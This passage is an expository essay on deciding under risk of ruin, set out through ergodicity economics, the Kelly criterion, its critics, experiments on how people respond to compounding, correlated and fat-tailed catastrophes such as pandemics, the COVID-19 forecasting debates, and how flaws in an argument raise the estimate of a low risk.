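Over the full 1,000 years, the society can expect 100,000 units without the activity but only about 63,800 with it. The second figure is the sum of 101 × 0.999^t over all years t from 1 to 1,000, because the society receives its 101 units in year t only if it has survived until then. An official who looks at only one year sees a benefit of 1 and an expected loss of about 0.1 (0.001 × 100), so the benefit seems to be ten times the expected loss.

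The one-year calculation leaves out most of what ruin would destroy. Ruin in the first year would destroy about 100,000 units rather than 100, so the expected loss is about 100 against a benefit of 1. In the last few years, ruin would destroy much less, so the activity becomes worthwhile. The plan with the highest expected value is therefore to avoid the activity for 991 years and take it up for the last nine.

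Expected value therefore leads to the right choice here when it is calculated over the right period. Some risks of ruin are still worth taking by this measure. If the annual risk were below about one in 50,000, running the activity for all 1,000 years would raise the expected total.

Discounting, which means counting future gains for less than present ones, has much the same effect as shortening the period. At a one-in-1,000 risk, an official who discounted the future by 3% a year would still reject the activity, but one who used a rate above about 11% would accept it.

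In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) give a similar example about a delivery robot. The robot earns 100 points per delivery, minus one for each time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% risk that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns an average of 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 points per trip, compared with 80 for the safe one.

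They use this to show that averages over a short period can mislead. But the expected total over many trips also gives the right answer. A robot that always takes the direct route makes an average of 99 successful deliveries before it is destroyed, so its expected total can never exceed 8,910 points, while the expected total for the safe route keeps growing. The safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip on. If the owner plans to scrap the robot after ten trips, the direct route is better.

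In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), Peters and Gell-Mann object to treating gambles as isolated events, because any gamble affects what people can do afterwards. Someone who loses a house in a bet cannot bet it again. This is a good reason to include the future in the calculation. Peters and Gell-Mann also argue that expected wealth is often the wrong thing to calculate, even over long periods, and their best-known example involves no sudden ruin.

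### When gains and losses compound

A player starts with $1 and bets everything on each toss of a fair coin. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so mean wealth grows by 5% a round.

After two rounds there are four equally likely results.

| Tosses | Wealth |
|---|---|
| Heads, heads | $2.25 |
| Heads, tails | $0.90 |
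| Tails, heads | $0.90 |
| Tails, tails | $0.36 |

After two rounds, the mean is $1.10, but three players in four have lost money. One head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or about 0.95 per round. Over a long game, heads and tails come up about equally often, so a typical player loses about 5% of their wealth each round.

After 100 rounds the mean is about $131, while the median player has half a cent. Only about 14% of players are ahead, because making a profit takes at least 56 heads. As *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) explains, a few players with enormous winnings dominate the average. More than half of the expected wealth comes from outcomes with at least 71 heads, which about one player in 60,000 gets. A group of 1,000 players would probably include nobody that lucky, so the group's average would usually be far below $131.

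The result depends on compounding. If the player bet one dollar each round, winning 50 cents or losing 40, the average gain of 5 cents a round would be a good guide to a long game. Peters and Gell-Mann call a quantity ergodic when its expected value matches its average over time for a single player. With fixed bets, the change in wealth per round is ergodic. When wealth compounds, the change in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic instead. Its average is the time-average growth rate, which is what one player experiences over a long run.

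The statisticians Chernoff and Moses advised in a textbook that if a game has a favourable expected value, it is wise to repeat it many times. But someone who repeatedly bets all their wealth on the coin game is nearly sure to lose it.

Compounding also makes rare large losses worse for time-average growth than frequent small ones with the same expected loss, even though expected wealth is the same. The table shows this for a household with no income or insurance. It compares several possible hazards, each with an expected loss of 1% of the household's wealth a year.

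| Share of wealth lost | Probability per year | Expected loss per year | Typical long-run loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Certain | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 1 in 50 | 1% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 1 in 90 | 1% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 1 in 99 | 1% | 4.5% |
| Everything | 1 in 100 | 1% | Everything, sooner or later |

For the 90% loss, for instance, the typical yearly factor is 0.1^(1/90) ≈ 0.975, a loss of 2.5%. A household that wanted its wealth to last would pay more to remove the rare large losses than the frequent small one, even if it did not especially dread disasters.

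This extra weight shrinks when people share their risks. If three people play the coin game, each with a separate coin, and divide their total wealth equally after every round, their typical growth rises from about −5% to +1.6% a round. With enough players, it would approach the mean of 5%. Peters and Gell-Mann accept that expected values can matter to a member of a large group that shares its resources. But pooling doesn't help if everyone's result depends on the same coin, as in a catastrophe that hits every household at once.

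### How much to stake

A player who is free to bet just part of their wealth can make the coin game profitable. In 1956 John Kelly of Bell Labs calculated the stake that maximises long-run growth in repeated bets, a rule now called the Kelly criterion.

If the player stakes a share f of their wealth each round, heads multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails multiplies it by 1 − 0.4f. The time-average growth rate is

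g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f).

Combining the logarithms gives

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1f − 0.2f²).

This is highest when 0.1f − 0.2f² is highest. Its slope is 0.1 − 0.4f, which is zero at f = 0.25, so the player should stake 25% of their wealth each round.

| Share staked | Mean growth per round | Typical growth per round | Median wealth after 100 rounds, from $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25% | 0.6% | $1.86 |
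| 50% | 2.5% | 0% | $1.00 |
| 100% | 5% | −5.1% | $0.005 |

Staking more always raises the mean, but typical growth peaks at a stake of 25% and becomes negative above 50%. A player who stakes 25% has a 69% chance of being ahead after 100 rounds, compared with 14% for a player who stakes everything.

### Does this refute expected utility?

Both sides of the debate accept this arithmetic, but Peters and Gell-Mann draw a bolder conclusion from it. They think decision theory went wrong by relying on expected values, which average over imaginary copies of a person, and then tried to fix the mistake with psychological utility functions. In their view, a person should maximise time-average growth and needs no utility function. When wealth compounds, the logarithm appears in the calculation because of how wealth changes over time, not because of how people feel about money.

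Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory makes no assumption about ergodicity. It ranks probability distributions, and it can apply to a single choice by one person. The average utility is used to compare options, so nobody has to receive it, either over time or by sharing with copies of themselves. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella likewise imagines outcomes that will not all happen. Peters's method, by contrast, does need an assumption about how wealth changes over time. In *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025), this means there is no definite answer about whether to play the coin game once, because the answer depends on what the player will face afterwards.

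Doctor and colleagues also give a counterexample to maximising growth. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each last three rounds.

- Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, with certainty. The person ends up with a thousandth of a cent.
- Process B multiplies wealth by 10 in each round with probability 0.9999. With probability 0.0001 it divides wealth by 10^200,000, which leaves practically nothing. The person has a better than 99.9% chance of ending up with $10 million.

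Nearly everyone would choose B, even though A has the higher growth rate. On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, A lowers wealth by 3 steps a round, while B changes it by 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 200,000 ≈ −19 steps on average. The growth rate gives enormous weight to the difference between having almost nothing and having 10^200,000 times less, even though that difference wouldn't affect anyone's life.

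A defender of growth rates could say that they describe long games, and that three rounds are too few. That is mathematically fair, but a defender who says it concedes that growth is the wrong target for at least some choices with a definite end. The same objection applies equally to anyone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, since that person would also choose A. Expected utility theory avoids this objection only because it allows other utility functions, including ones for which the worst possible outcome is not infinitely bad.

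The economist Paul Samuelson made related objections decades earlier. In a 1974 paper with Robert Merton, he criticised the hope that the law of large numbers could make the logarithm the right utility function for everyone. Toda (2023) quotes the passage in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*.

The coin game illustrates this objection. After 100 rounds, a player who stakes 25% each time has a 96% chance of being richer than one who stakes everything on the same tosses, and this chance approaches 100% as the game gets longer. But staking everything gives a mean of $131, compared with about $3.50 for staking 25%. Someone who cares only about the mean can understand all the odds and still stake everything, and someone more cautious than a Kelly bettor can reasonably stake less than 25%.

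Economists often describe such attitudes with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. It is 0 for a person who maximises expected money and 1 for a person who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, as Kelly's method does. In the coin game, a person with a coefficient of 2 would stake about 12.5%. Toda shows that in a standard investment problem, the share of stocks that maximises growth also maximises expected utility only when the coefficient is 1. With a coefficient of 2, the investor should hold half as much in stocks.

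The choice of coefficient matters a great deal for catastrophes. A one-in-99 chance of losing 99% of one's wealth is as bad as a certain loss of 1% with a coefficient of 0, 4.5% with a coefficient of 1, and 50% with a coefficient of 2. A household can't choose among these coefficients on the basis of compounding alone unless it has already decided that it wants long-run growth.

Peters (2011) reports another of Samuelson's objections, from 1979, that time averages have limited relevance because they assume an infinite amount of time. Peters answers that expected values make a worse assumption, an infinite number of parallel universes, because real periods can be long but there is only one reality.

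This argument works against the view that an expected value forecasts what will happen. It doesn't refute Doctor and colleagues, who use expected utility to rank options and don't expect anyone to receive the average. People also take only a limited number of large risks in a lifetime. Most buy a house or choose a career a few times at most, which is too few for the typical growth rate to become nearly certain.

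Toda calls Peters's approach pseudoscience mainly because, he says, it has produced few testable predictions. He asks what it would advise someone who lives through youth, middle age and retirement, earns an uncertain income, and must decide at each stage how much to spend and how much to invest. Economists can write down this problem and solve it. Doctor and colleagues similarly argue that people need money at particular times, such as when they are raising children, and don't simply want the largest possible fortune at the end. This is a real gap in a theory that aims to replace expected utility. But "pseudoscience" goes too far, because Toda himself names a testable prediction about investors' portfolios, and a laboratory experiment had already tested a similar one.

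Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, regard Peters's approach as traditional growth maximisation with a new metaphysical justification. Peters and his co-authors denied in a reply that their theory works only where uncertainty has disappeared (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen et al., 2023). The coin game supports them on this point, because one player in seven is still ahead after 100 rounds despite a growth rate of −5%. The game doesn't settle whether those players' gains should get more weight than a growth rate gives them.

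### Do people adjust to compounding?

Whether people follow a theory of what they should do doesn't settle whether the theory is right, but Peters's approach also predicts behaviour. If people try to make their wealth grow, they will maximise expected money when gains and losses add up, and the expected logarithm of their wealth when gains and losses compound. Their coefficient of risk aversion would then rise from 0 in the first case to 1 in the second. If each person has one fixed attitude to risk, the coefficient would be the same in both cases.

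Meder, Rabe and colleagues tested this in Copenhagen in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021). Eighteen people gambled in a brain scanner on two separate days, starting each day with 1,000 kroner (about $155). They first watched how nine abstract images changed their wealth. On one day, each image added or subtracted a fixed amount of up to 428 kroner. On the other day, each image multiplied their wealth by a fixed factor, from roughly a half to roughly two. Each day they then made 312 choices between two gambles, each a fair coin toss between two images, without seeing the results. At the end of the day, a computer picked ten of their chosen gambles at random and applied the outcomes to their wealth, with a maximum payment of 2,000 kroner a day.

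The most likely value of the coefficient was about 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. It rose for every participant, by an average of 1.00, exactly the increase the theory predicted.

The raw choices matched the predictions less closely. In 25 of each day's choices, a coefficient of 0 favoured one gamble and a coefficient of 1 favoured the other. In these choices, participants picked the gamble with the higher expected logarithm 72% of the time on the multiplicative day, as predicted. They picked it 49% of the time on the additive day, although the prediction was that they would mostly avoid it.

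Doctor and colleagues, who had seen an earlier version of the study, disputed the analysis. It treated each choice as if the participant would be paid for that gamble alone, but participants received only a final sum that depended on ten gambles together, and expected utility theory applies to that sum. The limits on payments also meant that wealth was never purely additive or multiplicative. Effects that multiply are also harder to judge than effects that add, so participants may have been more cautious on the multiplicative day simply because they were less sure of the odds.

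Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, including Peters, then ran a larger experiment to address some of these criticisms (*Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, 2026). They registered their plan before collecting data and analysed results from 58 participants. This time participants saw their wealth on the screen throughout, every choice changed it immediately, and their payment was proportional to their final wealth. The researchers also removed the limits that had distorted what participants saw while learning the images. Each person made 160 choices in an additive session and 160 in a multiplicative one.

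The group's coefficient was about 0.10 in the additive session and 1.06 in the multiplicative session, and every participant's coefficient again rose. People who were more cautious in one session tended to be more cautious in the other (a correlation of 0.44), so individual differences in attitude to risk persisted.

The new results are strong evidence that people become more cautious when losses compound, but weaker evidence against expected utility. Skjold and colleagues say they tested one interpretation of the theory, in which each person applies the same utility function to every gamble separately. Someone who always valued the final payment by its logarithm could behave much like their participants. This person would be fairly relaxed about each gamble in a long additive session, where it may be a small part of the final total, and more careful in a multiplicative session, where each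 gamble scales the whole total. Researchers would have to calculate what expected utility predicts when applied to the final payment to separate the two theories.

The experiments were also unusual in that nobody could lose their own money, and the researchers still used some controls to keep wealth within a range. Skjold and colleagues cite an earlier study by Haghani and Dewey, in which people repeatedly bet on a biased coin. The growth-maximising stake was 20% of their money. They staked about 15% on average, but stakes varied widely between people and between rounds. Many people seem to have some feel for compounding, although a good deal of the betting was poor, which the average doesn't show.

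### Betting close to ruin

Kelly's formula assumes that the player can always continue. In the coin game, a player who stakes 25% of their wealth each round may end up with very little, but their wealth never reaches zero. Real firms and households usually have to stop well before their wealth gets that small, as when a lender forecloses or a regulator closes a bank.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*, added an absorbing barrier to Kelly's problem. The player chooses a fixed share of wealth to stake every round. If wealth falls to a threshold, the game ends and the player keeps only a smaller residual. In their main example, the threshold is 100 and the residual is 10. The coin comes up heads 55% of the time and pays even money, so Kelly's formula gives a stake of 10% of wealth.

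A player with 110 who stakes 10% and loses the first toss falls to 99, which is below the threshold, and is left with 10. With a stake of 9%, the same loss leaves 100.1 and the player can continue. The smaller stake gives up very little growth and keeps the first toss from ending the game.

Zhang and colleagues proved that when wealth changes continuously and can reach the barrier, the best stake is always below Kelly's. The difference tends to grow as the barrier gets closer. In a very long game where Kelly's stake is 10%, a player whose wealth is 7.4 times the barrier should stake about 8.3%, and one at 2.7 times the barrier about 6.8%. A player far enough above the barrier should stake almost the full 10%.

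Making a game longer can call for more caution or less. In these two cases, the best stake first falls as the game gets longer, because the player has more time to hit the barrier. In still longer games, it partly recovers, because the benefits of growth keep accumulating while the player can lose the difference between the threshold and the residual only once.

An observer who doesn't know about the barrier will overestimate a player's risk aversion. A stake of 6.8% would suggest a coefficient of about 1.5, and a stake of 2% about 5. Yet all these players maximize the expected logarithm of final wealth, and their stakes differ only because some are closer to ruin. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is still an expected utility model, so explaining caution near ruin requires neither a special fear of disaster nor a new theory of choice.

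This simple model assumes that the player chooses one stake in advance and that every round is independent. A real investor could bet less as losses mounted. The model also can't show how much of people's caution in practice comes from being near a barrier rather than from their attitude to risk.

A barrier can also encourage risk if hitting it costs little. Suppose the residual is 90 instead of 10, and a player with 105 stakes 22%. A loss would leave them with about 82, but the rules give them 90. Because the player doesn't bear the full loss, the best stake can be higher than the Kelly stake. This happens only when wealth can jump past the barrier in a single step. An insurer's shareholders are in a similar position when one disaster can cost far more than the firm's capital.

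## What changes when harm spreads, and can its probability still be estimated?

Players of the coin game gain by sharing their wealth only if each tosses a separate coin. Insurance likewise works only if losses don't all happen at once.

### The same average from three different hazards

Suppose a million people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year. The expected toll is 100 deaths whether or not the deaths are correlated, because expected values add. But almost everything else about the toll, including how far it is likely to be from 100, depends on that correlation.

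| Link between deaths | Expected deaths | Standard deviation | What usually happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | Between 80 and 120 people die |
| Contagion | 100 | 1,000 | In half of all years, at most one person dies |
| One shared fate | 100 | 10,000 | Nobody dies, but once in 10,000 years everybody does |

If the deaths are independent, each person adds about 0.0001 to the variance, so the total variance is 100 and the standard deviation is 10. The chance of more than 150 deaths is about one in a million. If either everyone dies or no one does, the standard deviation is 1,000,000 × √0.0001 = 10,000.

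In the contagious case, an average of one death a year occurs without contagion, and each death leads directly to an average of 0.99 more. Each initial death therefore results in an average of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 deaths, including itself. The other figures in that row assume that both counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for random counts. Someone who watched this hazard for a few years would probably think it killed far fewer than 100 people a year.

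Even a very weak correlation between deaths matters in a large population. Suppose each of a million people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, and every pair has the same correlation ρ, which is 0 if deaths are independent and 1 if everyone lives or dies together. The variance of the death toll is then about 100 × (1 + 1,000,000ρ). A correlation of just 0.0001 raises the standard deviation from 10 deaths to about 100.

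### Where pooling stops working

Suppose the hazard destroys houses instead, and a million owners each insure theirs for $200,000. Expected claims are $20 million a year, or $20 per owner. If the losses are independent, an insurer that holds another $6 per owner can pay for 130 houses, which is enough in more than 99% of years. With 100 million owners, the extra reserve needed for the same protection falls to 60 cents per owner.

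If a single flood would destroy all the houses, the insurer needs $200 billion to pay every claim. That is $200,000 per owner, so the owners might as well save the money themselves. Adding more houses on the same flood plain doesn't reduce the reserve needed for each one. When losses are partly correlated, pooling removes only the part of the risk that owners don't share. If the correlation between any two owners' losses is ρ, the standard deviation of the average loss per owner never falls below √ρ times that of a single owner's loss, however many join.

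Insurers can often cover a risk shared by one locality by pooling it with risks elsewhere. If 10,000 such towns each stood on a different river and had a 1-in-10,000 chance of destruction every year, an average of one town would be destroyed each year. A fund large enough to rebuild five would fall short only about once in 1,700 years. Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, pool risks in a similar way when they cover both earthquakes in Japan and hurricanes in Florida. This method fails in a worldwide disaster because nobody is left outside it to pay.

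Taleb and colleagues, in their paper on precaution, recommend the 1/n rule, a simple form of diversification in which an investor puts equal amounts into n funds. No single failure can then ruin the investor, even if the investor's model of one fund is wrong. They add that if the funds tend to fail together, the investor should also put less money at risk overall. They apply the rule to pollution too, preferring small amounts of many unrelated pollutants to a large dose of one. This makes sense if doubling a dose more than doubles the harm. But using more substances also raises the chance that at least one is unexpectedly dangerous in small doses.

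### How connections make tails fat

Contagion can produce a fat tail even when the first event is ordinary. R is the average number of further cases that each case causes. If R is below 1, a chain that starts with one case has an expected total of 1/(1 − R) cases, which is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99.

When R is exactly 1, the average chain size is infinite. If the counts are again Poisson, the chance that a chain reaches at least n cases is about 0.8/√n, so 0.8% of chains reach 10,000 cases and 0.08% reach a million. A chain is only a tenth as likely to reach 100 times as many cases. This pattern is called a power law, meaning that the chance of exceeding a size x is proportional to x^(−α). Here α is 1/2, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. If R is above 1, a chain can keep growing until it runs out of people to infect or until they change their behaviour.

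The same model can describe banks whose failure brings down other banks. Taleb and colleagues give the 2008 crash as an example. Financial firms had become more dependent on one another over the preceding decades, while figures showing calm since the 1980s made the system look safe.

Uncertain growth is another route to a fat tail, as Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) explain in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*. Suppose an epidemic grows at a constant daily rate r, so that after t days it has multiplied by X = e^(rt). Nobody knows r in advance, but it has an exponential distribution (a thin-tailed one) with a mean of 10% a day. Then

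P(X > x) = P(r > ln x / t) = x^(−10/t).

X has a power-law tail with an exponent of 2 after five days, 1 after ten and 1/2 after twenty. A lower exponent means a heavier tail, so by day twenty modest uncertainty about the growth rate has produced enormous uncertainty about the toll.

Uncertainty about the growth rate also raises the expected toll. An epidemic known to grow at a continuous rate of 10% a day multiplies by about 400 in 60 days. If the rate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, the expected multiple is about 4,060, even though the average rate is still 10%.

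Real epidemics slow down, so these formulas become unreliable when extended very far. The result also depends on the distribution of growth rates. If growth rates follow a bell curve, the toll is log-normally distributed, with a long tail that eventually becomes thinner than that of any power law.

Shared components can cause disasters without any harm spreading. If a country's farmers all plant nearly identical potatoes, one blight can destroy the whole crop. Taleb and colleagues use the potato famine of the 19th century to illustrate this danger of monoculture. But connections also protect people. A region with a failed harvest can import food, and a power grid can make up for a broken generator. Connections often reduce moderate losses while making the worst ones possible, so Taleb and colleagues are too sweeping when they claim that interdependence increases the probability of ruin, ultimately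 to the point of certainty.

### The four quadrants

Taleb and colleagues combine the two distinctions in a table.

| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin tails** | I: safe | II: safe, but with calculated risks |
| **Fat tails** | III: safe, but with rigorous risk management | IV: the precautionary principle applies |

Falls from ladders belong in quadrant I and pandemics in quadrant IV. Small price changes that affect a whole economy might belong in quadrant II. Nuclear power seems to fit quadrant III, since Taleb and colleagues think an accident could do great harm, but only regionally. They make an exception for nuclear power in very large quantities, so the same technology can change quadrant as its use expands.

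The table classifies hazards by the harm they could do, not by their probability, so two hazards in quadrant IV could differ a millionfold in how likely they are. People can also disagree about where a hazard belongs. Taleb and colleagues put genetically modified crops in quadrant IV because the plants can spread and because so many people eat them. A harmful crop could therefore affect many people, but neither fact shows that any of these crops is harmful.

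The distinction is most useful for answering arguments that compare death counts. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb objects to the argument that Americans shouldn't worry about Ebola because it killed only two of them in 2016. If a newspaper reported that two billion people had suddenly died, Ebola would be a much more likely cause than smoking or diabetes. Each case of a contagious disease raises the risk to people nearby, unlike a drowning in a swimming pool.

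Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo make the same complaint about a calculation from the first months of COVID-19. John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford, and his co-authors had estimated that in most of the hotbeds they studied, the daily risk to a person under 65 was about the same as that of driving between 13 and 101 miles. If the figures are right, one person can use the comparison to decide whether to go out, but a government can't use it to predict how many people will die if everyone goes out, because each infection changes the risk to others. Still, the fat tail alone doesn't justify spending more on Ebola than on diabetes, because the government also needs some idea of how probable a huge outbreak is.

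### Why past averages mislead

The simplest power law is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event is larger than x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible size. If the exponent α is above 1, the mean is αm/(α − 1). If α is 1 or below, the mean is infinite, because ever rarer and larger events keep adding to it without limit.

The worst share q of events supplies a share q^(1 − 1/α) of the mean. For an exponent of 1.1 and the worst 1% of events, this is

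0.01^(1 − 1/1.1) ≈ 0.66.

Two thirds of the mean therefore comes from the worst 1 in 100 events. A record of 100 events has a 37% chance of containing none of these, and its average will then be about a third of the true mean. A much longer record has the same problem with rarer events. The worst 1 in 10,000 events supply 43% of the mean, and a record of 10,000 events again has a 37% chance of missing them all.

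Taleb calculated how many observations it takes to estimate a mean as reliably as with 30 observations from a bell curve. The last column of the table gives his results for distributions with large losses on one side only.

| Exponent | Share of a Pareto mean from the worst 1% | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 22% | 737 |
| 1.25 | 40% | About 1.9 million |
| 1.125 | 60% | About 186 trillion |

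This is also a problem for insurers, even when losses are independent. With thin tails, an insurer can halve the typical error in its average claim by selling four times as many policies. With an exponent of 1.1, it needs to sell about 2,000 times as many. If the exponent is below 1, pooling raises the typical cost per member until the losses approach some upper limit.

A quiet record can't establish that a distribution has a thin tail, because fat-tailed distributions also produce long quiet periods. But a single enormous event can show that the tail is fat. Taleb gives the example of Argentina's stock market, which fell so far on 12 August 2019 that this one day changed what could be inferred about the tail from the whole record.

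A record without an event limits how frequent the event can be, but even a thousand years without one are compatible with a yearly risk of 0.1%. If the event would kill a billion people, that risk amounts to a million expected deaths a year.

### How fat is the tail of pandemics?

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected death toll estimates for 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. They estimated a tail exponent of about 0.62, which implies an infinite mean.

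An epidemic can't kill more people than are alive, so the distribution of death tolls has a finite mean and its tail can't follow a power law forever. Cirillo and Taleb make this point themselves and describe the mean as only apparently infinite. They stretch the scale so that the 2020 world population of 7.7 billion corresponds to infinity, while tolls far below that hardly change. They then fit a power law on the stretched scale and convert the result back into deaths. For epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people, they obtain a mean of 20.1 million, compared with an average of 13.9 million in the historical record.

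The objection therefore rules out an infinite mean, but it doesn't make the historical average reliable, because the limit is about 50 times the worst toll on record. The mean also depends on where the limit is. With an exponent of 0.62, a population ten times as large would multiply the mean by about 2.4, even though the historical data would be the same. The exponent is also uncertain. The range within two standard errors of the estimate is about 0.4 to 1.7, which includes exponents that give a finite mean even without a limit.

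Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, found that a log-normal distribution fits the same 72 epidemics about as well. A power law was adequate only for the 21 largest, those with more than about 350,000 deaths. The estimated exponent also kept rising as he raised the minimum size, as it would with log-normal data. He concludes that nobody has established a fat tail in the strict sense, and that the mean may be finite even without a population limit.

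Corral makes a good objection to the power law, but the log-normal curve he fits is hardly more reassuring. Its mean is about 25 million deaths per epidemic, five times the average in the data. Half of that mean comes from epidemics that would kill more than 13 billion people, which is impossible, but capping every toll at 7.7 billion still leaves a mean of about 14 million. The historical average looks too low on either curve, and there isn't enough data to tell which curve is right.

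Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner argue in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020) that the list of epidemics suffers from "astounding selection bias", since chroniclers recorded the most famous disasters and missed most of the rest. The list includes no epidemic that originated in sub-Saharan Africa before HIV/AIDS, which it dates to 1920. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo reply that small outbreaks don't matter because the study was about large epidemics, and that random selections of 30 epidemics from the list give similar exponents.

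The first half of this reply is right, because omitting small outbreaks doesn't change the shape of the tail above 1,000 deaths. The second half doesn't answer the objection. If chroniclers were more likely to record an epidemic that killed a million people than one that killed 5,000, every selection from their records has the same bias, and the tail will look fatter than it is.

A separate dataset gives some support to the fat tail. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues studied 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, 182 of which had known death tolls. They measured intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population, partly to avoid the problem that total deaths have an upper limit. They found a power-law tail with an exponent of 0.71, and the exponent stayed similar when they randomly changed every observation by up to 50%.

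Marani and colleagues also found that the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold, so a single long-run average would be misleading even if the tail never changed. The yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza ranged from 0.27% to 1.9% over the four centuries. At the 2000–2019 rate of epidemics, they would expect an epidemic that intense about every 400 years. If new diseases emerged three times as often, the interval would fall to 127 years.

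### The dispute over single-number forecasts

These disagreements also affected how people judged forecasts of COVID-19. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo argued that a single number for deaths in a pandemic is a bad forecast even if it turns out to be right. When a distribution has a fat tail, nearly all outcomes fall far below the mean, and a few lie far above it. They wanted governments to consider the extreme outcomes in the tail and act early, while stopping an outbreak still takes few resources.

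Ioannidis and colleagues called this a strawman, because serious modellers forecast a whole distribution of outcomes. They thought the problem was that the forecasts had been badly wrong. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of the US state of Georgia reopening, but 896 people died. They accepted that governments should take extreme forecasts seriously when a disease is new, but wanted implausible ones abandoned as better data came in. *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (International Institute of Forecasters, 2020) described both sides as seeing a failure of forecasting. Ioannidis considered the forecasts necessary but unreliable, while Taleb rejected basing decisions on single numbers at all.

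The statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out that Ioannidis had himself estimated in April 2020 that fewer than 40,000 Americans would die of COVID-19 that season. Deaths passed that number later that month. In *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Gelman, 2020), he concluded that single-number forecasts are nearly useless and that forecasting a distribution is very hard.

Later evidence supports this. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead by 24 teams. Ranges that should have contained the true number 95% of the time contained it less than half the time during the growth phases of three major waves. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* reports that about two thirds of the models did worse than assuming that cases would stay the same. Ioannidis and colleagues were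 right that modellers publish distributions, but those distributions were far too narrow when cases were rising quickly. Both evaluations concern cases over a few weeks, which should be easier to predict than the total deaths in a pandemic.

Such forecasts are also hard to score because people react to them. If a forecast of 100,000 deaths leads people to stay at home, and 10,000 die, the forecast may still have been accurate about what would have happened if people hadn't changed their behavior.

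Ioannidis and colleagues also argued that a government planning for the worst case of a disease should consider the worst case of its own measures. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's forecasting record. They cited an estimate that prolonged lockdowns could cause 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths between 2020 and 2025. Uncertainty about a pandemic is a reason to act early, but it doesn't show that every drastic measure does more good than harm.

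### When the calculation may be wrong

For some possible disasters there is no record at all, and the only estimate comes from a scientific argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an estimate is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. The full probability is

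P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and if so, a 1-in-1,000 chance that the catastrophe happens. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The true probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed, so checking the argument would be more useful than refining its estimate.

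A 1-in-1,000 chance that an argument is flawed is not an especially pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They distinguish three places where an argument can fail.

- The theory can be wrong. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about the heat from radioactive decay.
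- The model can leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test neglected a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.
- The calculation can contain a slip. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units.

Their main case is particle accelerators, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. Physicists had put the risk from an exotic form of matter at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The physicists' argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

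The safety case was flawed because it relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, and nobody on Earth could have observed its destruction. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had run for five years. When they corrected for it, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can have a correct conclusion, so finding a mistake doesn't always raise the estimated risk.

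*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10^(−40) that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would create a dangerous black hole. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence by itself. Ord and colleagues considered a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, counting the destruction of the Earth as 6.5 billion deaths. Even if the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure.

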